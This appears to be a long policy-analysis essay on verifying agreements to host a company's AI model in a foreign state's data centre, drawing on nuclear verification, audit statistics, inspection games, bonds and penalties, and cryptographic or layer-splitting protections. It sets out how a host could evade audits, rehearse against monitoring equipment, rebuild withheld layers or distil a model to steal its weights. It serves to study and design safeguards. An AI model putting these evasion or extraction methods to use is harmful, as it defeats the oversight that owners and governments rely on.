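In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began the Trilateral Initiative so that the agency could verify plutonium and uranium that the two states had removed from their weapons programmes. The partners worked out the thresholds and drafted a model legal agreement. In 2000 American scientists at Los Alamos showed Russian visitors an instrument fitted with an information barrier. It tested plutonium from a weapon and displayed the results as coloured lights. The Russian laboratory at Sarov built another but did not demonstrate it to the Americans until 2009. The initiative had ended in 2002, and neither state had placed any material under the agreement.

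The technical difficulties were mostly on the inspector's side. A host can shield the measuring device and cut its cables to protect its secrets, but an inspector needs to know what every chip inside the device does to trust its result. A modern processor has far too many components for anyone to check them all, and cutting the chip open to examine it destroys it. Threshold tests can also be passed by a plain lump of weapons-grade plutonium that has never been in a warhead. Comparing each item with a known warhead avoids this problem, but the inspector then has to be sure that the known warhead was real.

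Politics did at least as much harm. The United States and Russia lost interest after 2001, and their later treaties did not require anyone to confirm that an object was a warhead. New START, in force from 2011 until February 2026, let inspectors use a radiation detector to confirm that an object declared non-nuclear was in fact non-nuclear. That is much easier than confirming that an object is a warhead, because the absence of radiation reveals nothing about a weapon's design.

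Britain and Norway took up the work in 2007. They designed an information barrier together and in 2009 rehearsed dismantling a mock weapon, with Norway playing the nuclear state and Britain the inspector. At Princeton, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built an instrument around the 6502, a processor from the 1970s. Its few thousand transistors are large enough to examine under a microscope, and its makers are unlikely to have planned for its use in arms control decades later. This is the most convincing answer so far to the fear of hidden functions, but it works because a radiation measurement needs very little computing.

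Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston had proposed a method without electronics in 2014. Neutrons pass through the warhead and make countable bubbles in a row of detectors behind it. If a genuine warhead would add 300 bubbles to one detector and 450 to another, the host secretly starts them at 700 and 550. A genuine warhead then brings every detector to 1,000, so the inspector learns nothing about its shape, while a fake produces uneven counts. To deter the host from matching the starting counts to a fake, the inspector decides at random which set of detectors goes with the reference warhead and which with the item under test. A Princeton team later made a version work on metal cubes, but no treaty has used the method on a weapon.

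### What carries over to AI

The PAL is the closest precedent for sending a company's model to a foreign data centre in encrypted form. Both rely on a secret kept elsewhere, which protects files better than bombs. A twelve-digit PAL code needs a mechanism that limits wrong guesses, whereas a modern encryption key is too long to guess, even for a thief with a million copies of the file. The comparison fails once the asset is unlocked, because weights can be copied and a bomb cannot. The Americans can take back an unlocked bomb if the pilot returns with it, but changing a key does nothing about weights that someone has already copied.

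Portal monitoring at missile factories is a poorer precedent for AI models. It relied on the size of a missile stage, whereas a disk of weights fits in a coat pocket. Counting is also less useful for models, because a single hidden copy is enough to defeat the monitoring. Nuclear inspectors could tolerate small errors, since a rival could still deter a state that hid ten warheads out of several thousand.

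AI inspectors would also lack a signal like plutonium's radiation, which its owner cannot turn off and which made the yes-or-no instrument possible. Computation leaves little trace beyond heat and power use, which show that a chip is busy but little about what it is working on. A verifier therefore has to rely heavily on records and signals from machines the custodian runs, so the distrust nuclear engineers had towards one small instrument extends to the whole data centre. That is why some proposals for checking AI try to avoid any chip that both sides would have to trust.

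## When is it in a distrusted party's interest to keep the terms?

A distrusted party will still keep the terms if it expects to lose more by cheating than it could gain. Random audits can create that expectation with little effort when the forbidden activity has to happen many times, as when a custodian answers thousands of banned requests. They do much less against a single act, such as copying the weights. Deterrence fails if the cheater can keep what it took and the other side can no longer punish it.

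### How likely must detection be?

Suppose company A's terms forbid state B to use the model for surveillance, and B is considering it anyway. Let G be what B gains if A never finds out, L what B loses if A does find out, and q the probability that A finds out. If B complies, it gains and loses nothing. If B cheats, it gains G with probability 1 − q and loses L with probability q, so its average result is (1 − q)G − qL. B does better to comply when this is negative, which means:

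q > G/(G + L)

If G is 10 and the penalty L is 40, in the same unit, the threshold is 10/50, or 20%, so A needs only slightly more than a 20% chance of catching B. If L is 90, slightly more than 10% is enough.

The same calculation applies to A, which might hide a function in a software update that sends the ministries' questions back to its headquarters. If caught, A would risk losing its customers in the region and its reputation with other governments. B's testers have to find such functions often enough that the risk is not worth taking.

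B still has a copy of stolen weights after A learns of the theft, so the formula is wrong to assume in this case that a cheat who is caught gains nothing. B gains G for certain and complies only if qL is greater than G, which raises the threshold for q from G/(G + L) to G/L. With the same numbers, it rises only from 0.2 to 0.25. But unlike G/(G + L), G/L can exceed one. If the copy is worth 50 to B and the penalty is 40, B profits from the theft even when A is certain to notice.

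Cryptographers have built a similar idea into their protocols. They traditionally designed for semi-honest opponents, which follow the procedure but try to learn what they can from the messages, and malicious opponents, which may do anything. Protection against malicious opponents was usually too slow to be practical. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell added a third kind, the *covert adversary*, which is willing to cheat, but only if it expects to go undetected. They thought this described many companies and governments, which would not risk the embarrassment of exposure. Their definition requires the honest parties to detect any attempt to cheat with at least a stated probability, called the deterrence factor.

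One of their protocols lets two parties compute a result without showing each other their data. One party prepares a scrambled version of the calculation and the other runs it. Because the preparer could secretly scramble a different calculation, it has to send two versions, and the other party opens one at random to check it. A preparer who tampered with one version has a one in two chance of being caught. With ten versions the chance is nine in ten, as with the sealed earthquake sensors. In its simplest form, the two-version protocol takes only about twice the work of one designed for semi-honest opponents. But a cheat who escapes detection may learn the other side's secrets, and one who is caught may face no penalty beyond exposure.

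Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, applies this reasoning to data centres in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. Cankaya assumes that even hostile states will want to hide any breach of an agreement. This helps the defender, because a covert attacker has to get past every layer of checks on every attempt, while an open one can try as often as it likes. Cankaya also points out that attackers can rehearse in secret on replicas of the monitoring equipment and use only the methods that worked. A's real chance of catching B may therefore be well below the rate A measured in its own tests.

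### How many audits does that take?

Suppose A's verifier can pick requests at random from B's records and establish whether each one was allowed, using network taps and sealed audit machines of the kind Cankaya proposes. If a fraction f of the requests is illicit and the verifier audits n of them, the chance that all n are clean is (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore:

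q = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If one request in a thousand is illicit, 224 audits bring q, the chance of catching at least one violation, to 0.2. The total number of requests hardly matters, so 224 audits are about as effective for ten million requests as for a hundred thousand. If the auditors recognise only half the violations they examine, they need about twice as many audits to reach the same q.

The number rises steeply as the violations become rarer. The table assumes that B's data centre handles ten million requests a day.

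| Illicit requests in the day | Audits needed for a 20% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 224 |
| 100 | About 22,300 |
| 1 | 2,000,000 |

If n random audits find nothing, the verifier can be 95% confident that the illicit share is below about 3/n, because a larger share would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Three hundred clean audits put the limit at 1%, and ten thousand put it at 0.03%. At that limit, ten million requests a day could still include 3,000 illicit ones, and one may be enough to do the harm if, for example, the answer contains a working cyberweapon.

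The verifier can improve its odds by concentrating its audits on suspicious requests. If a filter flags 1% of the traffic, and that 1% contains 90% of the illicit requests, the verifier needs about 22,000 audits instead of two million for a 20% chance of finding at least one illicit request. But B will try to learn which requests the filter flags and disguise its own.

Random audits therefore work best against violations that require a lot of computation or many queries, such as secret training runs and distillation. A thief needs to copy the weights only once and can do so without querying the model, so the theft may never appear in the records the verifier samples.

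### Will the verifier keep looking?

If B always complies, A pays for audits that never find anything and will be inclined to cut them. B would then have a reason to start cheating. Game theorists call this an inspection game. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the field to studies of arms control in the 1960s.

In a simple version, A decides each month whether to inspect. A loses 1 by inspecting, which always catches a violation in time, and loses 20 if it misses a violation. As before, B gains 10 if it cheats undetected and loses 40 if it is caught. A does equally well whether or not it inspects if B cheats one month in twenty, and B does equally well whether or not it cheats if A inspects one month in five. At those rates, neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, so B cheats 5% of the time and A loses an average of 1 a month.

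A does better by committing to an inspection rate in advance. If it inspects in slightly more than one month in five whatever happens, and B believes that it will, B stops cheating and A's cost falls to about 0.2 a month. Avenhaus and colleagues call this leadership. A could make the commitment believable by paying an independent auditor years ahead or by writing the rate into the agreement. It should choose the months at random, because if B knew when the inspectors were coming, it could comply in those months and cheat in the others.

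### What a shared future adds

The penalty for cheating can also be the loss of future cooperation. Suppose B receives R in each period when both sides cooperate, T in a period when it cheats, and P in every period after the arrangement breaks down. The discount factor d is what one unit in the next period is worth to B today. It is lower if B is impatient or doubts that the arrangement will last.

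Suppose too that A ends the arrangement for good when it catches B. By cheating once, B gains T − R now. With probability q it then loses R − P in every later period, and those losses are worth d(R − P)/(1 − d) today. B therefore cooperates if:

d·q·(R − P)/(1 − d) ≥ T − R

The weaker the monitoring, the longer B must expect the arrangement to last before keeping the terms is in its interest. Suppose that in each period B gets 5 from cheating (T), 3 from keeping the terms (R) and 1 after cooperation ends (P), and let d be the weight B gives the next period's payoff relative to this one's. If A always catches B, d has to be at least 0.5. If A catches B only one time in five, d has to be at least 0.83. If B discounts the future only because the arrangement might end, it must expect the arrangement to last at least two periods in the first case and six in the second. Faster detection also helps,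 because it shortens each period and leaves B less time to profit before the penalty.

If a lease has a fixed end date, B has nothing to lose by cheating in the last period. If A expects that, neither side has much reason to behave well in the period before, and the same reasoning carries back to the beginning. People are usually more cooperative than this. Elinor Ostrom reports in *Property Rights and Land Policies* (Ingram and Hong, 2009) that when each person in an experiment decides once whether to contribute to a shared fund, average contributions are about 40–60% of the best level for the group. But the subjects were individuals playing for modest sums, and a ministry may be more calculating. A and B would do better with a lease that renews automatically than with one that has a known last day.

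### When nobody has cheated and the alarm goes off

Real audits are sometimes wrong. If an audit wrongly flags one innocent request in 10,000, a verifier that audits 10,000 requests a day will get about one false alarm a day. If one request in a million is illicit, the verifier will find a real violation about once every hundred days, among about a hundred false alarms.

Cankaya gives two innocent causes of an alarm: a cosmic ray that flips a bit in a chip, and audit software that misjudges an unusual case. If A treats every alarm as a breach, the agreement will soon collapse. If A dismisses alarms, B can pass off real violations as faults. *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter on inspection strategy, observes that both sides want to avoid false alarms, and that inspected parties behave legally in the vast majority of cases.

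False alarms also weaken B's incentive to comply, because B may be penalized even if it does. In the repeated game, suppose the chance of an alarm in each period is 0.2 if B cheats and 0.05 if it complies. Only the 0.15 difference gives B a reason to comply, and the discount factor it needs rises from 0.83 without false alarms to about 0.91. If a single alarm ends the arrangement, it will last only about 20 periods on average even if B always complies.

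Economists have studied this problem in cartels. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models companies that agree to keep their output low and prices high, but cannot see how much the others produce. When the price falls, they cannot tell whether a rival has cheated or customers are buying less. They respond to any fall below a set level with a price war of fixed length, then return to cooperation. In the model nobody cheats, yet price wars still break out when demand is weak. The companies have to fight them anyway, because if weak demand were accepted as an excuse for low prices, each company would have a reason to cheat.

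A and B could use the same method by agreeing that A will temporarily suspend B's access if the number of alarms in a month reaches a set limit. At one false alarm a day, A expects about 30 a month. If the limit is 47, an honest B will be suspended about once in 34 years. But a dishonest B could make 10,000 illicit requests a month, adding about ten alarms, and still have roughly an 85% chance of staying below the limit in any one month. On average, it would be suspended after six or seven months.

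*Inspector Leadership Games* (1992) shows that when checks continue indefinitely and both sides discount the future, all that matters is the average time until an alarm if the inspected party complies and the average time if it cheats. The parties can also bargain over these averages. B will want the first to be long, and A will want the second to be short.

Someone still has to find out what caused an alarm. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system for typical errors before relying on it, and to agree on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends with a finding of either malice or technical error. Investigators might begin by rerunning the request on a second machine. This would clear B if the audit machine was at fault, but not if one of B's own chips had made an error, because the original record would still be wrong.

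Aumann and Lindell set a stricter standard, under which the protocol may flag a party as a cheater only if that party cheated. Later cryptographers added a certificate of cheating that the injured party can show to outsiders and that nobody can forge to frame an innocent party. This proof would help A if B's punishment depended on other governments, which may not take A's word.

A simpler solution is to apply the penalty regardless of intent. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, advises attaching threats to visible acts, for example by penalising people for carrying weapons rather than for using them. A and B could agree that a missing log counts as a breach, whatever the reason. B would then be penalised for some honest mistakes, but it would also have a reason to maintain its machines and supervise its staff. Supervision matters because a technician could sell the weights and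 keep the money while the state bears the loss.

### What makes the loss real?

A cannot have B arrested, so the loss in the formula has to come from something A can do. It can revoke its keys and stop sending updates. B then loses the advantage A's model has over the best substitute, which shrinks as open-weight models catch up. A's government may also be able to hold back future chips, as the US government can with data centres in the Gulf.

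B can also make itself easier to punish. Schelling notes that the "right" to be sued is one of a company's legal privileges, because few people would lend to a borrower they could not take to court. A state can give itself the same advantage by accepting arbitration abroad and keeping assets where foreign courts can seize them.

A bond can also raise L. If A can catch B only one time in ten, L has to exceed 90. B's existing loss is 40, so it could deposit slightly more than 50 with a third party and forfeit the money if it broke the terms. But if A received the forfeited money, A would profit from a false accusation.

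The economist Oliver Williamson's solution is to choose a hostage that is valuable to the giver but nearly worthless to the holder. Parisi (2017) illustrates this with a king under siege who must hand over one of his daughters and chooses the uglier one, so that his enemies will be less inclined to keep her. Both sides usually value collateral about equally, so B's forfeited bond should go to a charity or a fund that A doesn't control, although A would then receive no compensation for a real breach.

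The weights make a poor hostage by this test, because B could use them as well as A can. A purpose-built site is much better. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) links such commitments to specialised investments that cannot be reversed. If B builds power lines and cooling systems to suit A's racks, B loses much of that money when A leaves, and A cannot take them away. Two rival states could also exchange hostages, as rulers once did, by each hosting a data centre that belongs to the other. If one state seized the data centre it hosted, the other could retaliate in kind, provided the two sites were worth about the same.

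Whoever holds a bond must also be willing to declare it forfeit. Schelling imagines a house buyer who bets a third party $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000. The bet is meant to convince the seller that the buyer cannot go higher, but the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. A and B might likewise agree after a breach that they would both rather return the money and carry on. If B expects this, the bond won't deter B from a breach, so the agreement should not let A and B release the money by mutual consent.

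### Penalties cheap enough to use

Suppose that A would lose 30 in revenue by withdrawing from B's data centre, and has lost only 5 from B's breach. A wants B to believe that A would withdraw after a breach. But once the breach has happened, A would rather stay, and B can predict this. Schelling argued that, in general, such a threat is useless unless whoever makes it can arrange to have a reason to carry it out.

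Reputation can give A a reason to enforce the terms. Schelling notes that a union negotiating with many employers can say that a concession to one would weaken it with the others, an argument unavailable to a company with only one plant. Similarly, if B is one of twenty countries hosting A's model, the other nineteen will notice whether A lets B off for a breach. But they have to know about the breach, so A loses this advantage if it settles the matter in secret.

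A can also give up the decision. Schelling mentions trucks with signs saying that the driver does not control the lock and alarm, which makes it pointless to threaten the driver. A's keys could expire every month unless an independent auditor renewed them. But a false alarm or an auditor's mistake could then cut off hospitals and ministries before anyone had looked into it.

Threats of smaller penalties are easier to believe. A government that gives foreign aid may be unwilling to end it over a misuse of funds, and the recipient knows this. Schelling suggests cutting the aid slightly for each small misuse. The first few cuts do little harm and show the recipient that further misuse will bring more cuts.

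Ostrom found something similar among fishers, farmers and forest users who had managed shared resources for generations. Penalties in these long-lasting systems tend to be graduated, depending on the seriousness and context of the offence. In her chapter in Ingram and Hong, she adds that some users watch one another and punish offenders at some sacrifice to themselves, which a theory of short-term self-interest would not predict. They also keep to burdensome rules as long as they believe that most of the others do. These people often know one another, and that probably matters. In laboratory experiments, people overused a shared resource when they made decisions anonymously and without talking, but not when they could talk face to face. Regular meetings between A's and B's engineers, like those between the police and the Waqf in Jerusalem, may therefore be worthwhile.

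For A and B, a missing log might delay the next update by a week, and a proven banned use might suspend the ministries' access for a month. An attempt to copy the weights would end the arrangement. Even the penalties for minor breaches have to be large enough to deter them. If a minor breach is worth 0.5 to B and A catches one in five, the penalty has to exceed 2 for B to lose on average by breaching.

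If the only penalties are large, B can divide a large breach into steps that are each too minor to justify a penalty. Schelling warned about this tactic, and Jordan faced it at the Temple Mount.

The parties can also proceed in small steps. Schelling describes two people who each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other pays as well. If they pay in many small instalments, neither risks more than one instalment. Similarly, A could install last year's model first and send a newer one after a year of clean audits, so that B would gain less from an early theft.

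### When the penalty comes too late

Detection does not deter a breakout. If B's soldiers openly take over the data centre while readable weights are on the machines, B has already decided that the weights are worth more than anything A can still take away.

The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, compares the problem to that of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings don't help, because the one who is shot cannot retaliate later.

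Fearon works out when two states can avoid this. Suppose they are disputing a prize worth 1. Whichever attacks first has a 70% chance of winning, and fighting costs each side 0.1. Each can expect 0.6 from attacking first, and no division of the prize gives both that much. If fighting cost each side 0.25, each could expect only 0.45, and an equal split would satisfy both. In general, a stable peace is possible only if the advantage of attacking first, here 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, is smaller than the two sides' combined costs.

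Fearon doubts that this extreme case explains many wars. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same military technology until that July. He thinks a first-strike advantage more often narrows the range of deals both sides would accept, which makes other disagreements harder to settle. Rival states that share a data centre can widen that range by reducing what a state would gain by seizing it, for example by keeping the decryption keys in another country.

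A deal can also fail because it would make one side stronger. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands from Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both had wanted to avoid. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, meaning that a state cannot bind itself not to use its future strength.

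Hosting A's model could strengthen B in the same way. After three years B may have experienced engineers and a good model of its own, so it would lose 5 instead of 40 if A ended the deal. If the gain from cheating is still 10, the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.67. Audits that catch 30% of violations would be enough to deter B today, but far from enough by then. A may refuse the deal even if it is certain that B is sincere now, because it can foresee B's later interests. Fearon stresses that this kind of distrust requires no doubt about the other side's motives.

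Robert Powell (2006) traces several kinds of commitment problem to large, rapid shifts in power. He also argues that states fail to divide something that seems indivisible because they cannot commit to a division. This diagnosis is more hopeful than Hassner's view of sacred places, because slowing the shift in power might make a deal possible. Fearon finds that bargaining over strategic territory leads to war only if even the smallest possible transfer would cause a sudden jump in one side's chances of winning a war. He also notes that European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains, which gave the rivals less reason to attack.

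Rival states could apply both lessons to chips by installing them in small batches and letting each side add equal capacity. They cannot do this with an ordinary copy of the weights, because whoever obtains a readable file has the entire model at once. Some researchers have therefore looked for ways to run a model without giving any one party a complete copy.

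## Can a model be divided so that no party can run it alone?

Cryptographers have two ways to divide a model so that no party can run it alone, but both make a large language model at least a thousand times slower. Giving each party different layers of the model is much faster but less secure. In 2018 experiments on small models, a party that lacked one layer could often restore full performance with about 40% of the compute used in the original training, and much of the performance with far less.

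### Sharing a secret number

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a number among several people so that a chosen number of them can recover it, while any smaller group learns nothing. Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The arithmetic is modulo 17, which means that only the remainder after dividing by 17 counts. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random number from 0 to 16, here 5, and writes f(x) = 7 + 5x. The three shares are:

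f(1) = 12, f(2) = 17 = 0, f(3) = 22 = 5

The function is a straight line, and the secret is its value at x = 0. Two points determine a line. The first two people hold the values 12 and 0, which are one step apart, so the slope is −12, or 5 modulo 17. The secret is one step back from 12, so it is 12 − 5 = 7.

Someone who knows only that f(1) = 12 cannot rule out any secret. A secret of 7 would need a slope of 5, a secret of 8 would need a slope of 4, and all 17 slopes were equally likely, so more computing power doesn't help. Adding a random multiple of x² to f raises the number of people required from two to three.

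Company A, state B and an independent auditor could split the decryption key for the weights in this way, so that any two of them together could unlock the model. Each share is as long as the secret being split, so splitting a short key produces far less data than splitting the huge file it protects.

To run the model, someone has to combine the key shares, decrypt the weights and load them onto chips. If B operates those chips, it can copy the decrypted weights and will never need the other shares again.

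### Computing on numbers nobody can read

*Multiparty computation* (MPC) avoids this by never putting the shares of the weights together. Each party calculates with its own shares, and the parties combine only their results. The simplest shares are two random-looking numbers that add up to the secret. Suppose the model has to add a weight of 3 to an input of 4, again modulo 17. A holds 10 and 15, and B holds 10 and 6, since 10 + 10 = 3 and 15 + 6 = 4. A adds its two shares and gets 8, and B adds its two and gets 16. These results add up to 7, which is 3 + 4, and neither party has seen the 3 or the 4.

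Multiplication needs some preparation. A and B first obtain shares of two random numbers that neither knows, say 5 and 2, and of their product, 10. They then reveal how far the weight is from the first random number (3 − 5 = 15) and how far the input is from the second (4 − 2 = 2). This gives nothing away, because the random numbers hide the real ones. But it lets each party work out a share of the product:

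3 × 4 = 10 + (15 × 2) + (2 × 5) + (15 × 2) = 80 = 12

Every multiplication needs fresh random numbers, because reusing one would reveal the difference between two secret values. Running a language model also requires comparing numbers and calculating exponentials, which takes many rounds of messages between the parties. With these methods, those steps account for most of the work, whereas on an ordinary chip most of the work is multiplying large tables of numbers.

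*Homomorphic encryption* needs only one machine. It encrypts numbers so that B can add and multiply them without the key, and decrypting the result gives the same answer as calculating with the originals. B could store A's weights in encrypted form, run the model and obtain an encrypted answer. B could read that answer only if A decrypted it, so A could veto every answer. However, an encrypted number can go through only a limited series of multiplications before a slow step called bootstrapping has to refresh it.

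### How slow are these methods?

Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) reported in *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* that each multiplication takes more than 1,000 times as much computation with homomorphic encryption, and more than 24 times as much with MPC. They concluded that neither could be used to train large neural networks.

Both methods can now run a small language model. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used homomorphic encryption to run Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights, on a prompt of 128 *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. One pass through the model took 94.5 seconds on a single Nvidia H100 chip and 21.6 seconds on eight chips of another type. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) used MPC to run a similar model on 64 tokens in 10.6 seconds. That excludes the time to prepare 160 gigabytes of random material, which the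 two servers could use only once.

These figures make the methods look more efficient than they would be for A, because both systems were built to hide the customer's question. The machine's operator can read the weights in the first system, and the second treats the weights as public by default. A needs to hide the weights from B, and hiding both weights and questions adds more overhead.

*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems, 49 of which protect both. The largest model run with conventional cryptographic protection had 13 billion weights, a record set in 2024, while the largest public models had more than a trillion. The table gives the paper's projections of the time needed to generate one token. For comparison, an ordinary machine takes tens of milliseconds per token with a 70-billion-weight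 model.

| Method | 7–13 billion weights (published) | 70 billion (projected) | 405 billion (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC, two servers, random material prepared in advance | 23–38 seconds | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| MPC, three servers | 3 minutes | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| MPC and homomorphic encryption combined | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |
| Homomorphic encryption, one question at a time | 28 minutes | 4 hours | 23 hours |

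The systems rest on different assumptions, so the table does not rank them fairly. The first row, for example, leaves out about 1.4 terabytes of single-use material for the 70-billion-weight model, which would take about 20 minutes to send over a fast local network. Even without that transfer, a 200-token answer would take more than six hours. The service would be too slow for conversation even if the projections were wrong by a factor of ten. A ministry might, however, accept waiting 20 seconds for a small model to classify one confidential document.

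Apart from the problem of speed, 55 of the 62 systems protect only against semi-honest parties, which follow the procedure, and four protect against malicious ones. Two-server MPC would also require A to do half the work on its own machines, so A would need roughly as many chips elsewhere as B provides. That would remove much of the reason for using B's data centre.

MPC protects a secret only while the parties refuse to pool their shares, which *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) calls MPC's fundamental security assumption. Rivalry helps here, because two hostile states are less likely to collude than two firms with a common customer.

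Protected chips are a much faster alternative if both sides trust the manufacturer. *SecureInfer* (2025) describes a system that keeps only the sensitive parts of a language model in protected hardware and takes about twice as long as an unprotected GPU.

### Giving each party different layers

Martic and colleagues, mostly at the AI company DeepMind, proposed a method called *model splitting* that requires less computation. A neural network is a series of layers, each of which processes the numbers it receives from the one before. Suppose A holds the first layer and B holds the rest. To answer a question, A runs its layer and sends the resulting numbers, called activations, to B, which completes the calculation. In training, B also compares the result with the correct answer, works backwards to find how its weights should change, and sends A what it needs to correct the first layer.

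Both parties have to take part in every pass, whether they are using the model or training it. Nothing needs encrypting, so the main overhead is communication. Distance slows generation because a language model normally makes one pass per token. If a round trip between A's and B's machines takes a tenth of a second, each user gets at most ten tokens a second.

The obvious danger is that B already has nearly all of the model and can train a replacement for the missing layer. Martic and colleagues call this the *model completion* problem. They assume that the attacker has everything except the missing weights, including all the training data, and measure the difficulty as a fraction:

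hardness = training steps needed to recover a level of performance ÷ steps the original training took to reach it

The attacker uses the fastest retraining method available. A hardness of 1 means that the layers the attacker holds save it no work, and a hardness of 0.1 means that they save 90% of the work.

To estimate this, the researchers trained five models, reset one layer of each to random values and then retrained the models. AlexNet and ResNet50 classify photographs. A3C and Rainbow learn to play Atari games by trial and error, known as reinforcement learning, and IMPALA learns tasks in a three-dimensional game world the same way. Retraining all the weights together was usually fastest, but sometimes it was quicker to freeze the other layers and train only the reset layer. On A3C, the researchers also tried enlarging the reset layer, which gave worse results, and starting from different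 kinds of random values, which made no clear difference.

| Model | Cost of full recovery, as a share of original training |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 39–44% |
| ResNet50 | 34–36% |
| A3C | 11–66% |
| Rainbow, without records of the trained model's play | 70–71% |
| Rainbow, with those records | 39–52% |
| IMPALA | 39–51% |

The ranges show how the median varied with the missing layer. B may accept a weaker model that it fully controls, and partial recovery took much less training for the image classifiers. To regain 80% of the improvement that training had produced, AlexNet needed 8–22% of the steps it had originally taken to reach that level, and ResNet50 needed 10% or less.

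The number of missing weights had little effect on how hard they were to replace. Replacing A3C's first layer, which has less than 1% of its weights, took 66% as much training as the original model. Replacing its largest layer, which has 93% of the weights, took only 33%. Hardness also didn't differ significantly between a small AlexNet with 7 million weights and a large one with 55 million. A should therefore test which layers are hardest to replace, rather than assume that withholding more weights protects the model better.

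The game-playing models were generally harder to complete because an agent that has lost a layer plays badly and so produces little useful training experience. Rainbow's results show how much the trained model's records would help a thief. If A relies on splitting, it has to guard those records as well as its layer.

### Why 40% is an upper limit

These figures are upper limits on the security that splitting gave against this kind of attacker, because a real attacker may find a faster method than the few the researchers tried. One result suggests that finding one would not have been difficult. At the 90% performance level, every AlexNet layer had a hardness of exactly 0.5. The researchers first reduced the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the weights, after 60,000 batches of images in the original training and after 30,000 in retraining. The 0.5 therefore probably reflects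 this schedule more than the difficulty of replacing a layer, and an attacker could try reducing the rate sooner.

B would also see the activations that A sends. When B's ministries supply the questions, B has matching inputs and outputs for the missing layer and can train a replacement on those alone. The split protects A least when A keeps only the table at the start of a language model that turns each token into a fixed list of numbers. B could copy that table by recording each list as it arrives.

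The tests were harsher than reality in one way, because B may not have A's training data. But a state with its own data centre has the chips for retraining and might well be able to afford it. If a model cost $500 million to train, retraining at 40% of that cost would be $200 million. Splitting the model still slows a breakout. If the original training took three months, B would need about five weeks on the same number of chips to restore full performance, and A's government could use that time to respond.

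None of the five experiments tested a transformer, the design used in today's language models. Like ResNet50, transformers have connections that skip over layers. Martic and colleagues suggest that such connections spread what a model has learned across many layers, which would explain why ResNet50 was so easy to restore partially. The ResNet50 results are therefore the most relevant of the five, and they are among the least reassuring. Das and colleagues report severe attacks in 2026 on systems that split or shuffle a model without cryptography. Some attacks recovered weights that shuffling was meant to hide, and others reconstructed users' inputs from the activations.

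### Keeping one essential step

A could try to keep only a secret key, which is much smaller than a layer. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024), short for open-access, monetizable and loyal, proposes models that anyone can run on their own machines, but only with the owner's permission for each question. The user sends the owner a hash of the question. If the owner approves, it uses the secret key to create a permission that works only for that question. The model gives a good answer with a valid permission and a useless one without it. The hash conceals the question, so A could authorise a ministry's request without reading it, but A would not know what it was approving.

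An ordinary password check would fail, because B has the program and could delete the check. The permission has to be part of the calculation itself. *OML*, a talk on the same work (Cheng, 2025), describes this as keeping a very small piece of "critical compute" with the owner and giving users the rest. This is close to model splitting in which A holds a tiny share. The A3C result gives some reason to think a small part can be hard to replace, but A would have to establish this for its own model, against an attacker who can study everything else.

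Homomorphic encryption can divide a model with a mathematical guarantee. A gives B encrypted weights, and B needs A to decrypt the answers. Cheng and colleagues estimate that this makes the model 1,000 to 100,000 times slower. Scrambling the program to hide the check from B adds almost no overhead, but a determined expert may be able to unscramble it.

OML 1.0, the version the team built, tries to catch cheats afterwards instead of requiring permission in advance. The team trains secret pairs of questions and answers, called fingerprints, into the model. A company that hosts the model signs a licence, puts down a deposit and agrees to report every use. Inspectors then pose as customers and ask the secret questions. If the model gives the secret answer and the host has not reported the query, the host loses its deposit. By the same arithmetic as for random audits, a host that conceals 10%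 of its queries has about a 1% chance of passing 44 of these tests (0.9^44). Cheng reports that 24,576 fingerprints fitted into a model with 8 billion weights without making it less useful.

Fingerprinting works for a public service, which inspectors can query, but they could not query a copy that B's ministries used only inside their own buildings. A also cannot take the model back once B has the file, so fingerprints may give A grounds for a penalty but cannot let it stop B from running the model.

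### Copying a model from its answers

However well A hides the weights, B's ministries still receive answers, and B can use them to train an imitation by distillation. Cheng and colleagues prove that no scheme of their type can be perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited queries and computing power. They also estimate how many answers are enough for an imitation:

N = C × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

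Here d measures the complexity of the model, ε is the error the imitator will accept, δ is the chance that the attempt fails, and C is a constant. Halving the acceptable error quadruples the number of answers needed. The owner therefore has to cap the number of queries, but the formula doesn't give a usable cap, because nobody knows the right values for a large language model and the proof leaves out the computation needed to find the best imitation.

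A strict cap would also interfere with the service. A data centre that handles ten million requests a day produces more than three billion answers a year, so even a small share reserved for the ministries would come to many millions of answers.

A can make imitation harder by revealing less with each answer. Some services return the probabilities of possible next tokens along with the text, which gives an imitator more to learn from. In *From Models to Services*, a review of 120 studies, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) note that attackers can even steal proprietary weights through a query interface. A could supply only the text, charge for each query and use its audits to look for accounts that seem to be collecting training data. Each new model A releases also leaves existing imitations further behind.

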